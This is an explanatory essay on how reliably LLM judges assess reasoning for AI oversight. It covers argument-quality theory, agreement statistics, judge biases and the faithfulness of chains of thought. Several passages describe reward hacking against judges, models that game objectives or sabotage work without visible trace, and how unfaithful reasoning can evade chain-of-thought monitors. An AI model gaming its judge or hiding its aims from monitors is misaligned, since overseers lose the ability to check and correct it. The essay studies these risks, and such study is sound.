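# Can automatic judges reliably assess the quality of model reasoning for oversight?

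## What an automatic judge is asked to do, and how its reliability is measured

AI developers increasingly use one language model to assess what another has written. Researchers call the assessing model an LLM (large language model) judge. It may grade an essay, pick the better of two answers, or look for a mistake in the written steps of a solution. Human assessors are slower and more expensive, and some AI systems now write proofs and programs that few people can check. Several plans for supervising advanced AI therefore rely on automatic judges to tell good reasoning from bad.

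*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model's solution to a physics question about the violin. Part of the question is whether fitting a mute to the bridge raises or lowers one of the instrument's resonance frequencies. The model correctly answered that the frequency goes down, but the reason it gave was that the amplitude of the resonance decreases. A fall in amplitude does not show a fall in frequency. The frequency falls because the mute adds mass.

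The judge must assess a solution that has a correct answer but a bad argument for it. A reader who confuses amplitude with frequency may well find the argument convincing, since it uses the subject's vocabulary and reaches the right conclusion.

An argument consists of a conclusion and the premises offered to support it. Its logical quality is called cogency, and an argument is cogent if its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient for it. The violin solution fails on relevance, whether or not its premise about amplitude is true. An argument's effectiveness is how well it persuades its audience, cogent or not. Theorists also use the term reasonableness for how well an argument helps to resolve the issue, including how well it answers objections, and one detailed scheme separates 15 dimensions of quality. For AI oversight, the most important distinction is among correctness,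 cogency and effectiveness, because a judge can respond to one of them while its operators believe it responds to another.

Good steps can also end in a wrong answer. Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, gave three language models questions that require combining several facts, along with the evidence needed to answer them, and had people label the 2,598 responses. One question asked which of two films, "Please Give" and "Moonstruck", had the director who was born first. The model correctly found that the director of "Moonstruck" was born in 1926 and the director of "Please Give" in 1960, and concluded that the director of "Moonstruck" was born first, but then gave "Please Give" as its answer.

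The labellers checked separately whether the evidence supports each step, whether the steps address the question, and whether they establish the submitted answer. These checks roughly correspond to acceptability, relevance and sufficiency. In 28 responses, the answer was correct but the reasoning did not address the question or did not establish the answer. In another 199, the answer was wrong but followed from the reasoning if its premises were accepted, so a judge that checks only whether the conclusion follows would pass them all.

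How often a correct answer comes with bad reasoning depends on the model, and even more on what counts as bad. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions by three leading models of early 2026 to very hard physics questions. Of the 154 with a correct answer, 24 contained a false step, but the fault undermined the argument for the answer in only two of these, including the violin solution. In the others, the model corrected its mistake, made it in a side remark, or made a calculation error that did not affect the conclusion. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports a far higher rate for three small models, with between 50% and 69% of their correct answers having reasoning that scored below the paper's cut-off for soundness. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found unsound routes to the right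 answer in 4 of 29 solutions by GPT-5 and 12 of 25 by the smaller o4-mini, on problems chosen because another model had reached the right answer only by unsound reasoning. A score that drops for any weak step will mark down many solutions whose conclusions are well supported, so anyone testing a judge has to decide beforehand which faults it should report.

### The judge's task and its place in oversight

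Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, describe an LLM judge as a function that takes one or more texts, a criterion and sometimes a reference answer, and returns a verdict, perhaps with an explanation or suggestions for improvement. The verdict may be a score. In the scoring prompt from *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), the judge is told to assess only whether the stated reason supports the answer, and not to reward a recommendation for being kind, cautious or conventional. Other judges choose between two texts. In *Reasoning Consensus* (2026), the judge is given two explanations of the same final answer and replies with the letter of the better one. It cannot base its choice on whether the answer is correct, since both explanations share the same answer, and the prompt also excludes length as a criterion. A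 judge may also accept or reject a text. Yeadon and colleagues asked theirs whether a solution contained an error and, if so, at which step the first one occurred.

An LLM judge may not follow even carefully worded criteria. Chehbouni and colleagues cite experiments in which LLM judges applied their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt, and conflated separate criteria, such as fluency and relevance.

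One use of judges in oversight is to supply rewards in training. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce the kind of output that has earned a high reward. A computer can check a calculation or run a program against test cases, but Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that creative writing and experimental design are much harder to check this way, so developers in those areas depend on ratings from human experts or LLMs. Judges are also used in mathematics, because rewarding only a correct final answer reinforces any errors that happened to lead to it. Mang and colleagues therefore built a judge that scores the whole solution against a rubric for the particular problem. A model trained on a judge's scores may learn to raise them without doing the task better, which researchers call reward hacking.

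Judges also review completed reasoning. Many models write out a reasoning chain on the way to an answer, and a second model can read the chain and flag what looks wrong. Proponents of this practice, known as chain-of-thought monitoring, present it as one layer of oversight among several. Yeadon and colleagues argue that the case to worry about is an acceptable output from a bad process, since a model that games its objective or sabotages its work may leave nothing suspicious in the output. The solutions in their own study contained only ordinary mistakes, so they cannot show how a judge would fare against deliberate deception. A written chain also need not reflect the computation that produced the answer, so a judge may read a cogent argument when the model reached its answer in some other way.

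In debate, two models argue for opposing positions, or one proposes an answer and the other criticises it, and the judge decides. Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in the position of the judge in a consultancy. In debate, the opponent is meant to point out flaws that the judge would have missed, and experiments have supported this in some settings but not in others.

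These uses all belong to scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose work the supervisor could not reliably check unaided. The term's emphasis has shifted. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Amodei and colleagues in 2016 were concerned with making good use of limited human oversight, while Bowman and colleagues in 2022 had in mind systems that might outperform people at most of the relevant skills. An automatic judge eases the shortage of human attention, but it is much less obvious what to do when supervisors lack the ability to evaluate the work. If the supervised model is the most capable one that exists, any other model used as a judge will be weaker. Developers could have the model or a copy of it judge the work, but whatever makes the model untrustworthy may then affect the judge too.

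Experimenters imitate this situation by pairing models of unequal strength. In one of Elasky and colleagues' pairings, the judge could solve 12.5% of a set of abstract reasoning puzzles by itself and had to assess solutions from a model that could solve 62.5%. Such a judge is useful only if checking a solution takes less skill than producing one. The violin solution gives some reason for hope, because a judge can spot the fault just by noticing that the question concerns frequency and the argument concerns amplitude, without being able to work out the acoustics. *Comprehension Audits*, published in October 2026, reports no known documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

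### Consistent and wrong

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement across repetitions, raters or wordings. Validity is how well a score measures what its users take it to measure. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, random error makes a measurement unreliable, and systematic error makes it invalid.

A judge that always prefers the response it reads first would have perfect test-retest reliability (agreement with itself when it judges the same items again), but its verdicts would carry no information about the responses. Some real judges have a milder form of this defect. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured the test-retest reliability of 16 judges, and Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, scored highest, at 0.992. They also showed each pair of responses in both orders, so that an unbiased judge would favour the first position half the time.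 Qwen's share of verdicts for that position was 0.192 away from one half, the largest deviation of all 21 judges in the bias test. Its high reliability is also unsurprising, since Norman and colleagues ran every judge at a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's output.

Stronger judges are less biased by the order of the responses, but they still show some bias. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that MiniMax-M2.7, one of the more accurate judges in their main panel, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when they reversed the order. Asking the same judge repeatedly does little to improve accuracy. When Yang and colleagues took the majority of five verdicts from a very small model, its accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the verdicts mostly shared the same errors.

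Testing a judge's validity requires a standard to compare it with, which for the quality of an argument is usually human opinion. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, had three law students and three LLM judges rate GPT-5.4's analyses of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. On the comprehensiveness of the analyses, the LLM judges agreed with one another much more than the students did (0.41 against 0.09, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But the LLM judges' scores correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33). Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not a valid substitute for people.

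I̶t is not certain that the judges deserve all the blame.

With agreement as low as 0.09, the average of three students' ratings is a noisy standard, and a common correction for such noise suggests that even a perfect judge could hardly have correlated with it above about 0.5. Some tests of validity avoid this problem, such as checking that a cogency score stays the same when only the style of a text changes and falls when someone inserts a known error.

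### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who call almost every argument cogent will agree most of the time even if neither reads a word. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

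Suppose two raters read the same 100 arguments, each calls 90 of them cogent, and they agree on 84. If they had assigned labels at random at these rates, both would have said "cogent" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the arguments and "not cogent" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, for an expected agreement of 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. It is this low because the raters seldom agree on which arguments are not cogent. They agree on 82 cogent arguments, but of the 10 that each rater calls not cogent, only 2 are the same.

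Gaps of this size occur in practice. The law students agreed 97% of the time on whether a required step was present in an analysis, but kappa was 0.14. Raina and colleagues regard the low kappa as an artefact, since nearly every step was present and chance alone would have produced most of the agreement. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect with two veterinary examiners, who looked at the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide whether the animals were fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 dogs, nearly always that the dog was fit, and kappa was 0.18. When Kowalska and colleagues rearranged the data so that the two verdicts were about equally common, with still 53 agreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

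Comparing kappas from samples with such different mixtures would be a mistake, but the low value still matters for oversight. An overseer wants to find the bad arguments, and the two raters in the example showed almost no agreement about which those are. They might agree more on a sample with more bad arguments, but finding out would require collecting one.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

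α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha works for any number of raters and many kinds of scale, and can be used when ratings are missing (Krippendorff, 2011, *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*). Basic kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 5, but alpha can weight each disagreement by the square of the distance, so that the wider gap counts 16 times as much. In Krippendorff's own example, with four raters and 12 items, alpha is 0.743 if the numbers are treated as labels and 0.849 if the distances between them count. For two raters giving yes-or-no labels, alpha is close to kappa, and for the 100 arguments above it is 0.12.

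Both coefficients depend on the responses being judged as well as on the judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes this point about a related group of statistics, for which the choice of responses and the judge's errors can produce the same coefficient. A high figure may therefore reflect the test set more than the judge.

### False acceptance and false rejection

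A judge makes a false acceptance when it approves a wrong answer or flawed reasoning, and a false rejection when it rejects a right answer or sound reasoning. The more familiar term "false positive" is ambiguous in this literature. Elasky and colleagues use it for approving a wrong answer, but when a judge's task is to detect errors, it would mean a false rejection.

Agreement coefficients combine missed flaws and false alarms into one number, although judges can differ greatly in which of these errors they make. Yeadon and colleagues had eight judges read the physics solutions without an answer key. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 97% of the flawed solutions but also 92% of the sound ones. Claude Fable 5, the best of the eight, flagged 73% of the flawed solutions and 4% of the sound ones.

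A judge that catches 80% of flawed reasoning chains and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones can still raise mostly false alarms when flaws are rare. If 20 of 1,000 chains are flawed, the judge correctly flags 16 and wrongly flags 49.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed chains | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Sound chains | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All chains | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 65 flags are correct, about a quarter, because sound chains so outnumber flawed ones that even a small error rate on them produces more false flags than correct ones. If 200 of the 1,000 chains were flawed, the same judge would raise 200 flags, and 160 of them would be correct. Overall accuracy is also misleading here, since the judge classifies 94.7% of the chains correctly, while a judge that accepted every chain would classify 98% correctly.

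Whether this judge is reliable enough depends on how its verdicts are used. If people read every flagged chain, they find 16 of the 20 flawed chains by reading only 65 instead of 1,000. If the system blocks flagged chains automatically, it stops about three sound chains for every flawed one. Where a single flawed chain could do serious damage, four misses may be too many, even if false alarms are rare.

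In training, the relative harm of the two errors is different again. Elasky and colleagues argue that a false acceptance teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a false rejection only withholds a reward. That seems right if the false rejections are random. But if the 49 rejected sound chains share a trait, such as an unusual but valid method, training would discourage that method. In a debate between a right and a wrong answer, the two errors occur together, because a judge that accepts the wrong answer also rejects the right one.

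The 80% in the example is also an average over the flaws in a test set. If the flaws a model actually produces are ones the judge tends to overlook, more than four in 20 will get through, and training the model on the judge's verdicts can make such flaws more common.

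## Theories of what makes an argument good

Telling whether a judge has overlooked a flaw in an argument requires a standard for what counts as a flaw. Deductive logic provides the strictest standard. An argument is deductively valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false, and it is sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. Correct mathematical proofs meet this standard.

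Many good arguments outside mathematics have premises that don't guarantee the conclusion, even if they are true. Hitchcock, in *The Significance of Informal Logic for Philosophy*, gives the example of someone who concludes that it will probably rain because the morning's forecast put the chance at 90%. The argument is good even though the forecast could be mistaken. People also reason well from estimates they know are rough, and they can check such reasoning by changing the estimates and seeing whether the conclusion still holds.

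A sound argument can still be worthless. Any statement follows from itself, so "p, therefore p" is valid, and it is sound whenever p is true, but it gives someone who doubts p no reason to believe it. A judge that checked only for soundness would have to pass a solution whose only premise was the right answer.

Some logicians keep the deductive standard and add whatever premise an argument lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* gives the example of an argument that a diet pill must work because Dr. Oz, a television personality, says so. Adding the premise "if Dr. Oz says this, it must be true" makes the argument valid, but the added premise is bad. Critics find such reconstructions artificial. The two camps can agree that an argument is weak but disagree about whether the fault is in a premise or the inference, which is a problem when judges score the two separately.

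### Acceptable, relevant and sufficient premises

The philosophers Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair proposed a different standard, cogency, in their 1977 textbook *Logical Self-Defense*. A cogent argument has premises that are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it. Johnson and Blair helped to found informal logic, the study of arguments in ordinary language. Trudy Govier and T. Edward Damer used much the same criteria in their own textbooks.

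A premise is acceptable if it is reasonable for the audience to believe it. In *The Social Epistemology of Argument*, Govier distinguishes acceptability from acceptance, which is whether the audience does believe it. A false premise can be acceptable to people who have good reason to think it true, and people can refuse to believe a premise they ought to accept.

Judging arguments by whether their premises are relevant and sufficient, instead of by whether they are valid, allows finer distinctions. For example, one patient's recovery after taking a drug is relevant to whether the drug works, but far from sufficient to show it.

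The relevance and sufficiency criteria both have problems. Hitchcock doubts that every premise of a good argument must be relevant, since adding an irrelevant remark to a good argument usually leaves it clumsy but still good. He also points out that the sufficiency criterion is true by definition, since it requires the premises to give enough support without specifying how much is enough. Blair returned to the criteria about thirty years later in *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today* and concluded that they still have a place, though in much-modified roles.

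The philosopher Stephen Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958) helps explain sufficiency. Its example, "Harry was born in Bermuda, so he is probably a British subject", relies on the unstated rule that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. Toulmin calls this rule a warrant. "Probably" is a qualifier, which marks how strongly the warrant supports the conclusion. A rebuttal states an exception, for instance that neither of Harry's parents was a British subject. Hitchcock uses this analysis to tie sufficiency to the strength of the claim. Proving a conclusion beyond reasonable doubt requires a warrant with almost no exceptions, while proposing a hypothesis worth investigating requires only a warrant that sometimes holds. Damer adds that a good argument also answers the objections its author can anticipate.

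Douglas Walton and colleagues made sufficiency more concrete by cataloguing 96 argument schemes, or recurring patterns of reasoning. Many come with critical questions. For an argument from authority, these include whether the person is credible, whether the claim falls within their field, whether other experts agree and whether the person has evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies these questions to a student essay that opposes stockpiling nuclear weapons because Einstein did. Einstein's expertise in physics did not make him an expert on the politics of nuclear weapons, and some military experts disagreed with him. A judge can apply questions like these more easily than an instruction to rate sufficiency from 1 to 5.

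### Persuasion and the resolution of disagreements

Aristotle distinguished three means of persuasion: the reasoning (logos), the speaker's credibility (ethos) and the audience's emotions (pathos). He also discussed clear language, a style that suits the subject and a good order of presentation. On this account, an appeal to emotion or character is not necessarily a fault, because a speaker may need it to get an audience to consider a good argument.

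Pragma-dialectics, developed by the Dutch theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, describes an ideal discussion in which two parties try to resolve a difference of opinion on its merits. *The Pragma-Dialectical Approach to the Fallacies Revisited* (van Eemeren and Garssen, 2023) gives the latest version of its ten rules. The parties may not stop each other from stating or doubting a position, and anyone who states one must defend it on request. They must attack the position the other side actually holds and defend their own with relevant arguments. They may not invent unstated premises for the other side, disown their own, or misrepresent what both sides have already accepted. Fully spelled-out reasoning must be logically valid, and other reasoning must use an appropriate argument scheme correctly. Anyone whose defence fails must give up the position, and the opponent must give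 up the doubt if the defence succeeds. Both must also express themselves clearly and interpret each other fairly.

Logical validity is only one of ten requirements, and most of the others concern how the parties treat each other. A logically valid argument can still do nothing to settle a dispute, for example because it attacks a position that nobody holds.

### The 2017 taxonomy, applied to one argument

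*Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) combines these traditions into one scheme for rating arguments. Its three main dimensions are cogency, from logic; effectiveness, from rhetoric; and reasonableness, from the study of discussion. Eleven narrower dimensions fall under these three, and a rating of overall quality brings the total to 15.

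Their paper opens with an argument against the death penalty: everyone, including murderers, has an inalienable right to life, and sentencing people to death and executing them violates that right. The argument does not state its conclusion, that the death penalty is wrong. The table defines each dimension and applies it to this argument.

| Dimension | Definition | The death-penalty argument |
|---|---|---|
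| Cogency | The premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient | High for readers who accept the first premise |
| Cogency: local acceptability | Each premise is rationally worthy of belief | Open to dispute, since some people think murderers forfeit the right |
| Cogency: local relevance | Each premise counts for or against the conclusion | High |
| Cogency: local sufficiency | The premises together make it rational to draw the conclusion | High if nothing can justify violating the right |
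| Effectiveness | The argumentation persuades the audience or strengthens its agreement | Varies with the audience's view of rights |
| Effectiveness: credibility | The presentation makes the author worthy of belief | Middling: a measured tone, but no sources |
| Effectiveness: emotional appeal | It stirs emotions that make the audience more open to the arguments | Low: it describes no prisoner, victim or execution |
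| Effectiveness: clarity | The language is correct and unambiguous, without needless complexity or digression | High |
| Effectiveness: appropriateness | The style supports credibility and emotion and is in proportion to the issue | High: sober words for a grave subject |
| Effectiveness: arrangement | Issue, arguments and conclusion come in the right order | Fairly high: the general right precedes its application, but the conclusion is missing |
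| Reasonableness | The argumentation helps to resolve the issue sufficiently and in a way the audience accepts | Middling: a central consideration, with objections left open |
| Reasonableness: global acceptability | The audience accepts that the arguments deserve consideration and accepts how the author states them | High: supporters of the penalty can also discuss rights |
| Reasonableness: global relevance | The argumentation helps people reach a final conclusion on the issue | High, though some readers will care more about deterrence |
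| Reasonableness: global sufficiency | It adequately rebuts the objections its author could anticipate | Low: it asserts that murderers keep the right without saying why |
| Overall quality | The rater's judgement of the whole | Good or fair, depending mainly on the first premise |

Two fair and careful readers could disagree about the first premise. One believes that people have a right to life simply because they are people, so they can't lose it through anything they do. The other believes that murderers forfeit it. The second reader might also say that the argument begs the question, meaning that it assumes what it ought to prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives a clearer example, in which someone calls execution murder and concludes that it is wrong, when the dispute is over whether execution is murder. The philosophers Harvey Siegel and John Biro test for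 this by asking whether someone could know the premise without already knowing the conclusion. The first reader would say yes, because a general account of human rights supports the premise without mentioning executions.

Another disagreement concerns the step from premises to conclusion. A reader may accept that murderers keep their right to life but think that other considerations can outweigh it, for instance if executions saved innocent people. This reader rejects the unstated claim that violating the right is always wrong. A rater who treats that claim as a missing premise will lower the score for acceptability, while a rater who treats it as Toulmin's warrant will lower the score for sufficiency. When a judge and a person disagree about a narrow dimension, they may therefore have the same objection and be classifying it differently.

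Wachsmuth and colleagues had three raters apply the scheme to arguments from debate websites, using scores from 1 to 3. The raters agreed only moderately. Of the 304 texts that all three considered argumentative, 231 received the lowest score for global sufficiency, mostly because few writers answered any objection. Only one text received the top score. It opposed a ban on plastic water bottles and answered the objection about plastic by pointing to compostable bottles.

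Ratings of cogency and effectiveness were strongly correlated (0.81). The raters estimated effectiveness by reading the arguments, without measuring whether they changed anyone's mind, so they may have assumed that arguments they found logical would persuade others. Either way, a judge that responded only to persuasiveness could appear to assess cogency well on a collection like this. Detecting the problem would require arguments that are either cogent or persuasive, but not both.

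### Is quality in the argument or in its effect?

Theorists disagree about whether an argument's effectiveness is a kind of quality. Wachsmuth and colleagues recount that in 1969 Chaïm Perelman and a co-author asked whether a strong argument is one that persuades its audience or one that should. Siegel (2023), in *Arguing with Arguments*, gives priority to the second. In the sense that matters most to him, an argument is good to the extent that its premises make it rational to believe its conclusion. Siegel accepts that people can also legitimately assess arguments in other ways, such as by their persuasive force, but someone who calls an argument good because it persuaded them is reporting a reaction.

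Other theorists doubt that anyone can assess an argument from outside every point of view. *Four Critical Essays on Argumentation* quotes the philosopher Charles Hamblin's remark that truth and validity "are onlookers' concepts and presuppose a God's-eye-view of the arena". According to Hamblin, an outsider who steps in to settle a dispute can apply only their own standards. The essay concludes that anyone who calls an argument fallacious must consider its circumstances, its audience and its author's purposes.

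A proof with a false step is defective even if every reader accepts it. Hamblin is right that every assessor can be mistaken, but this does not mean that there is nothing to be mistaken about. Govier's notion of acceptability takes some account of the audience, because what people have reason to believe depends on what they know, but it does not make the audience's approval decisive. Blair, in *Argument and Its Uses*, distinguishes the norms for a logically good argument from the norms for using an argument well.

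If an argument's quality is only its effect on an audience, and the judge is the audience, then the judge cannot be wrong to accept an argument that persuades it. An overseer who wants to count the judge's false acceptances therefore needs a standard that does not depend on the judge's reaction. Someone still has to judge whether an argument meets that standard, so Hamblin's difficulty remains.

For some purposes, it may be enough to identify bad arguments. Hoffmann and Catrambone argue that people can identify features of objectively bad arguments, and propose eight criteria for this. In *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models*, Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues (2024) likewise separate research on what makes an argument ideal from research on what any argument must achieve or avoid. A judge that screens out flawed reasoning mainly needs the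 second kind of standard, but one that supplies rewards in training has a harder task because it must also rank arguments that all meet the minimum standard.

### Where fallacies fit

Textbooks have long taught people to spot bad arguments by learning the names of fallacies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy provisionally defines a fallacy as an argument that seems better than it is. Johnson and Blair define it as a common violation of one of their three criteria. Begging the question is a problem with a premise, an irrelevant attack on the speaker (ad hominem) fails on relevance, and a weak appeal to authority fails on sufficiency. In pragma-dialectics, a fallacy is any move that breaks one of the ten rules. Threatening an opponent is a fallacy because it stops the opponent from speaking freely. Neither approach needs a separate dimension for fallacies, and the 2017 taxonomy has none.

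Fallacy names are a poor basis for automatic judging because many of the patterns they describe also have legitimate uses, and a judge that penalises every instance will reject some good arguments. In a Danish television debate about separating church and state, one speaker told viewers not to listen to an opponent who wanted the separation "for his own personal sake". This is an attack on the person, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a conflict of interest can be a good reason for caution. Govier's chapter explains that such attacks are relevant when the audience cannot check a premise and must take the speaker's word for it, because the speaker's honesty and competence are then part of the evidence.

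People recognise fallacies well when the examples are plain. Van Eemeren and Garssen describe experiments on 24 types of fallacy, in which participants rated moves in short dialogues from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). Abusive personal attacks averaged 2.91, compared with 5.29 for similar moves that broke no rule. Direct threats averaged 1.86, compared with 5.41. The only fallacy rated above the midpoint was tu quoque (4.45), which dismisses a view because its advocate does not live up to it. The participants may have been partly right, since Govier argues that such inconsistency gives some reason to doubt an advocate's sincerity.

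The researchers wrote clear-cut examples with neutral content for these experiments. In later ones they disguised the fallacies, for instance by phrasing a threat as friendly advice, and participants judged the disguised versions less harshly. Van Eemeren and Garssen suggest that some people presume a position is well considered merely because reasons are given for it. An automatic judge's score on textbook fallacies may therefore be weak evidence of how it would handle the same faults in competent prose.

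### From arguments to reasoning chains

All these theories concern people arguing with other people, but a reasoning chain often has a different purpose. Hitchcock proposes that an argument is good if it performs its function well, and notes that people also use arguments to work out problems for themselves. A model's chain is supposed to lead to a correct answer and, for oversight, to let someone else check how the answer follows. The taxonomy's dimensions apply to reasoning chains to the extent that they serve those functions.

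*What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (Do, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) presents a scheme specifically for such chains, with two criteria besides the correctness of each step. A step is relevant if it is grounded in the question and addresses a necessary part of the solution, and coherent if it follows logically from the steps before it. Six experts in mathematics education labelled the steps of 200 solutions to mathematics problems, with three experts assigned to each half.

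Do and colleagues also use relevance as a criterion, but they ask whether a step helps to answer the question, whereas informal logicians ask whether a premise supports the conclusion. In the violin solution described earlier, a model inferred a lower frequency from a lower amplitude. An informal logician would call the premise about amplitude irrelevant. Someone using the newer scheme might accept it as relevant, since it concerns the effect of the mute, and mark the next step as incoherent. Relevance scores from the two schemes are therefore not interchangeable.

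Hitchcock's objection to requiring every part of an argument to be relevant is stronger for reasoning chains, which can contain abandoned attempts and side remarks. Do and colleagues count a solution as relevant only if every step is relevant. That rule suits someone who wants concise training examples, but one irrelevant step makes a solution fail even if the other steps prove the answer.

Sufficiency corresponds to coherence, but coherence is judged one step at a time. In ordinary factual reasoning, small uncertainties add up. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right given the steps before it, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60% (0.95^10). A judge that averages step scores would still rate this chain highly. Step labels can also miss a gap between the last step and the final answer. In the question about the two film directors, the model's reasoning pointed to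 one film, but it submitted the other. Do and colleagues treat the final answer as separate from the steps, so every step of that solution could earn full marks.

They recommend showing the judge only the question and the preceding steps when assessing a step, so that knowing how the solution turns out cannot influence the verdict. The judge may then be unable to tell whether an unusual step is a digression or preparation for a later one. A second reading of the complete chain could settle that and show whether the steps together establish the answer.

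In mathematics, a step is acceptable if it is correct. In other fields, acceptability still depends on evidence, and sometimes on trust. If a model reports that it ran a program and the tests passed, a judge without access to the records has to rely on that report. This is the situation in which Govier considers the speaker's reliability relevant. Evidence of the model's past accuracy would help the judge, but a confident tone would not. Global sufficiency is also worth keeping as a criterion, since a good chain of reasoning on an uncertain matter addresses the main alternatives to its answer.

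Emotional appeal is not a useful criterion for reasoning chains because there is no need to make the reader more receptive. A judge whose scores rose with emotional language would be measuring the wrong thing. Clarity is still useful because it makes errors easier to find, but a clear chain can be wrong.

Do and colleagues also found that relevance and coherence are correlated with correct answers. Among the school-level solutions with at least one invalid step, 52% of those whose steps were all relevant and coherent still reached the right answer, compared with 24% of the rest. These percentages come from only about 50 solutions. The two criteria cannot replace a check for correctness, because even the solutions that satisfied both contained an invalid step.

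### Whether the written steps produced the answer

Neither the taxonomy nor the scheme for reasoning chains covers faithfulness, which is whether the written steps reflect the process that produced the answer. Suppose two models write the same correct proof, word for word. One reached the result by working through the steps, and the other recalled the result and composed the proof afterwards. The two proofs must receive the same score on every dimension of quality, but only the first is faithful.

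Siegel distinguishes an argument as an abstract structure of premises and conclusion from the act of putting it forward, which helps to explain the omission. Cogency is a property of the structure, while faithfulness is a relation between a text and the process behind it, so even a good assessment of the argument cannot establish that the text is faithful. The closest idea that theorists discuss is sincerity, which Hitchcock includes among the conditions for performing the act of arguing properly. But sincere people can be wrong about what led them to a belief, and a model's chain of thought could likewise be inaccurate without any intent to deceive.

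Whether faithfulness matters depends on what the overseer wants to know. A sound proof supports its theorem however its author found it, so an overseer who only needs to know whether the answer is right can ignore faithfulness. It matters a great deal if the overseer reads the chain of reasoning as evidence about the model, for example to predict how it will handle the next problem or to find out whether it has an unstated aim.

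Do and colleagues found an association between good steps and right answers, but this does not establish that good steps lead to right answers, because a model that already has the right answer may be more likely to write good steps. They also instructed two models to make every step relevant and coherent, which raised accuracy on competition problems by an average of 1.1 percentage points. That instruction could have improved both the models' hidden computation and their written steps.

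Testing faithfulness requires intervening in the model's reasoning. An experimenter can alter a step, let the model continue from there and see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same whatever the steps contain, they probably contributed little to it, although the model may instead have corrected the alteration. If the answer changes, the model used the step, but the chain may still omit other influences on the answer. To look for such omissions, the experimenter can add a hint to the question. If the hint changes the answer and the chain gives only other reasons for it, the chain is an incomplete account of how the model reached it.

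## How far people agree about argument quality

Like the law students described earlier, who hardly agreed on how comprehensive a legal analysis was, Wachsmuth and colleagues agreed little with one another while building their 2017 taxonomy. Seven of them rated 20 argumentative comments on all 15 dimensions, with only short guidelines based on the definitions. Krippendorff's alpha was at most 0.22 on every dimension, although the raters had devised the scheme themselves.

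They discussed the results, rewrote the guidelines and cut the scale from four points to three. Three experts then rated 320 texts from debate websites. On the 304 texts that all three considered argumentative, alpha between the two experts who agreed most ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality, and was 0.44 for cogency.

Reporting only the best of the three pairs overstates how well the raters agreed. It leaves out whoever disagreed most, who may be a different person for each dimension. Even if all the pairs agreed equally well in the long run, one would have the highest agreement in any sample by chance. Selection made a large difference in the pilot study, where the best of the 35 possible groups of three raters reached an alpha of 0.60 on credibility, while alpha for all seven raters was at most 0.22.

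In *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025) calculated alpha for each of three groups that had rated the same 304 texts: all three experts, students new to the subject, and crowd workers (people paid online to do small tasks).

| Dimension | Best pair of experts | All three experts | Students | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cogency | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
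| Effectiveness | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Reasonableness | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Overall quality | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

Wachsmuth and colleagues also point out that at least two of the three experts gave the same cogency score to 91.8% of the texts. But there were only three scores to choose from and the top one was rare, so three people scoring at random, in the proportions of the final cogency scores, would produce a majority about 90% of the time. Unanimity is more informative, because the experts were unanimous on cogency for 40.1% of the texts, compared with about 20% for random scoring.

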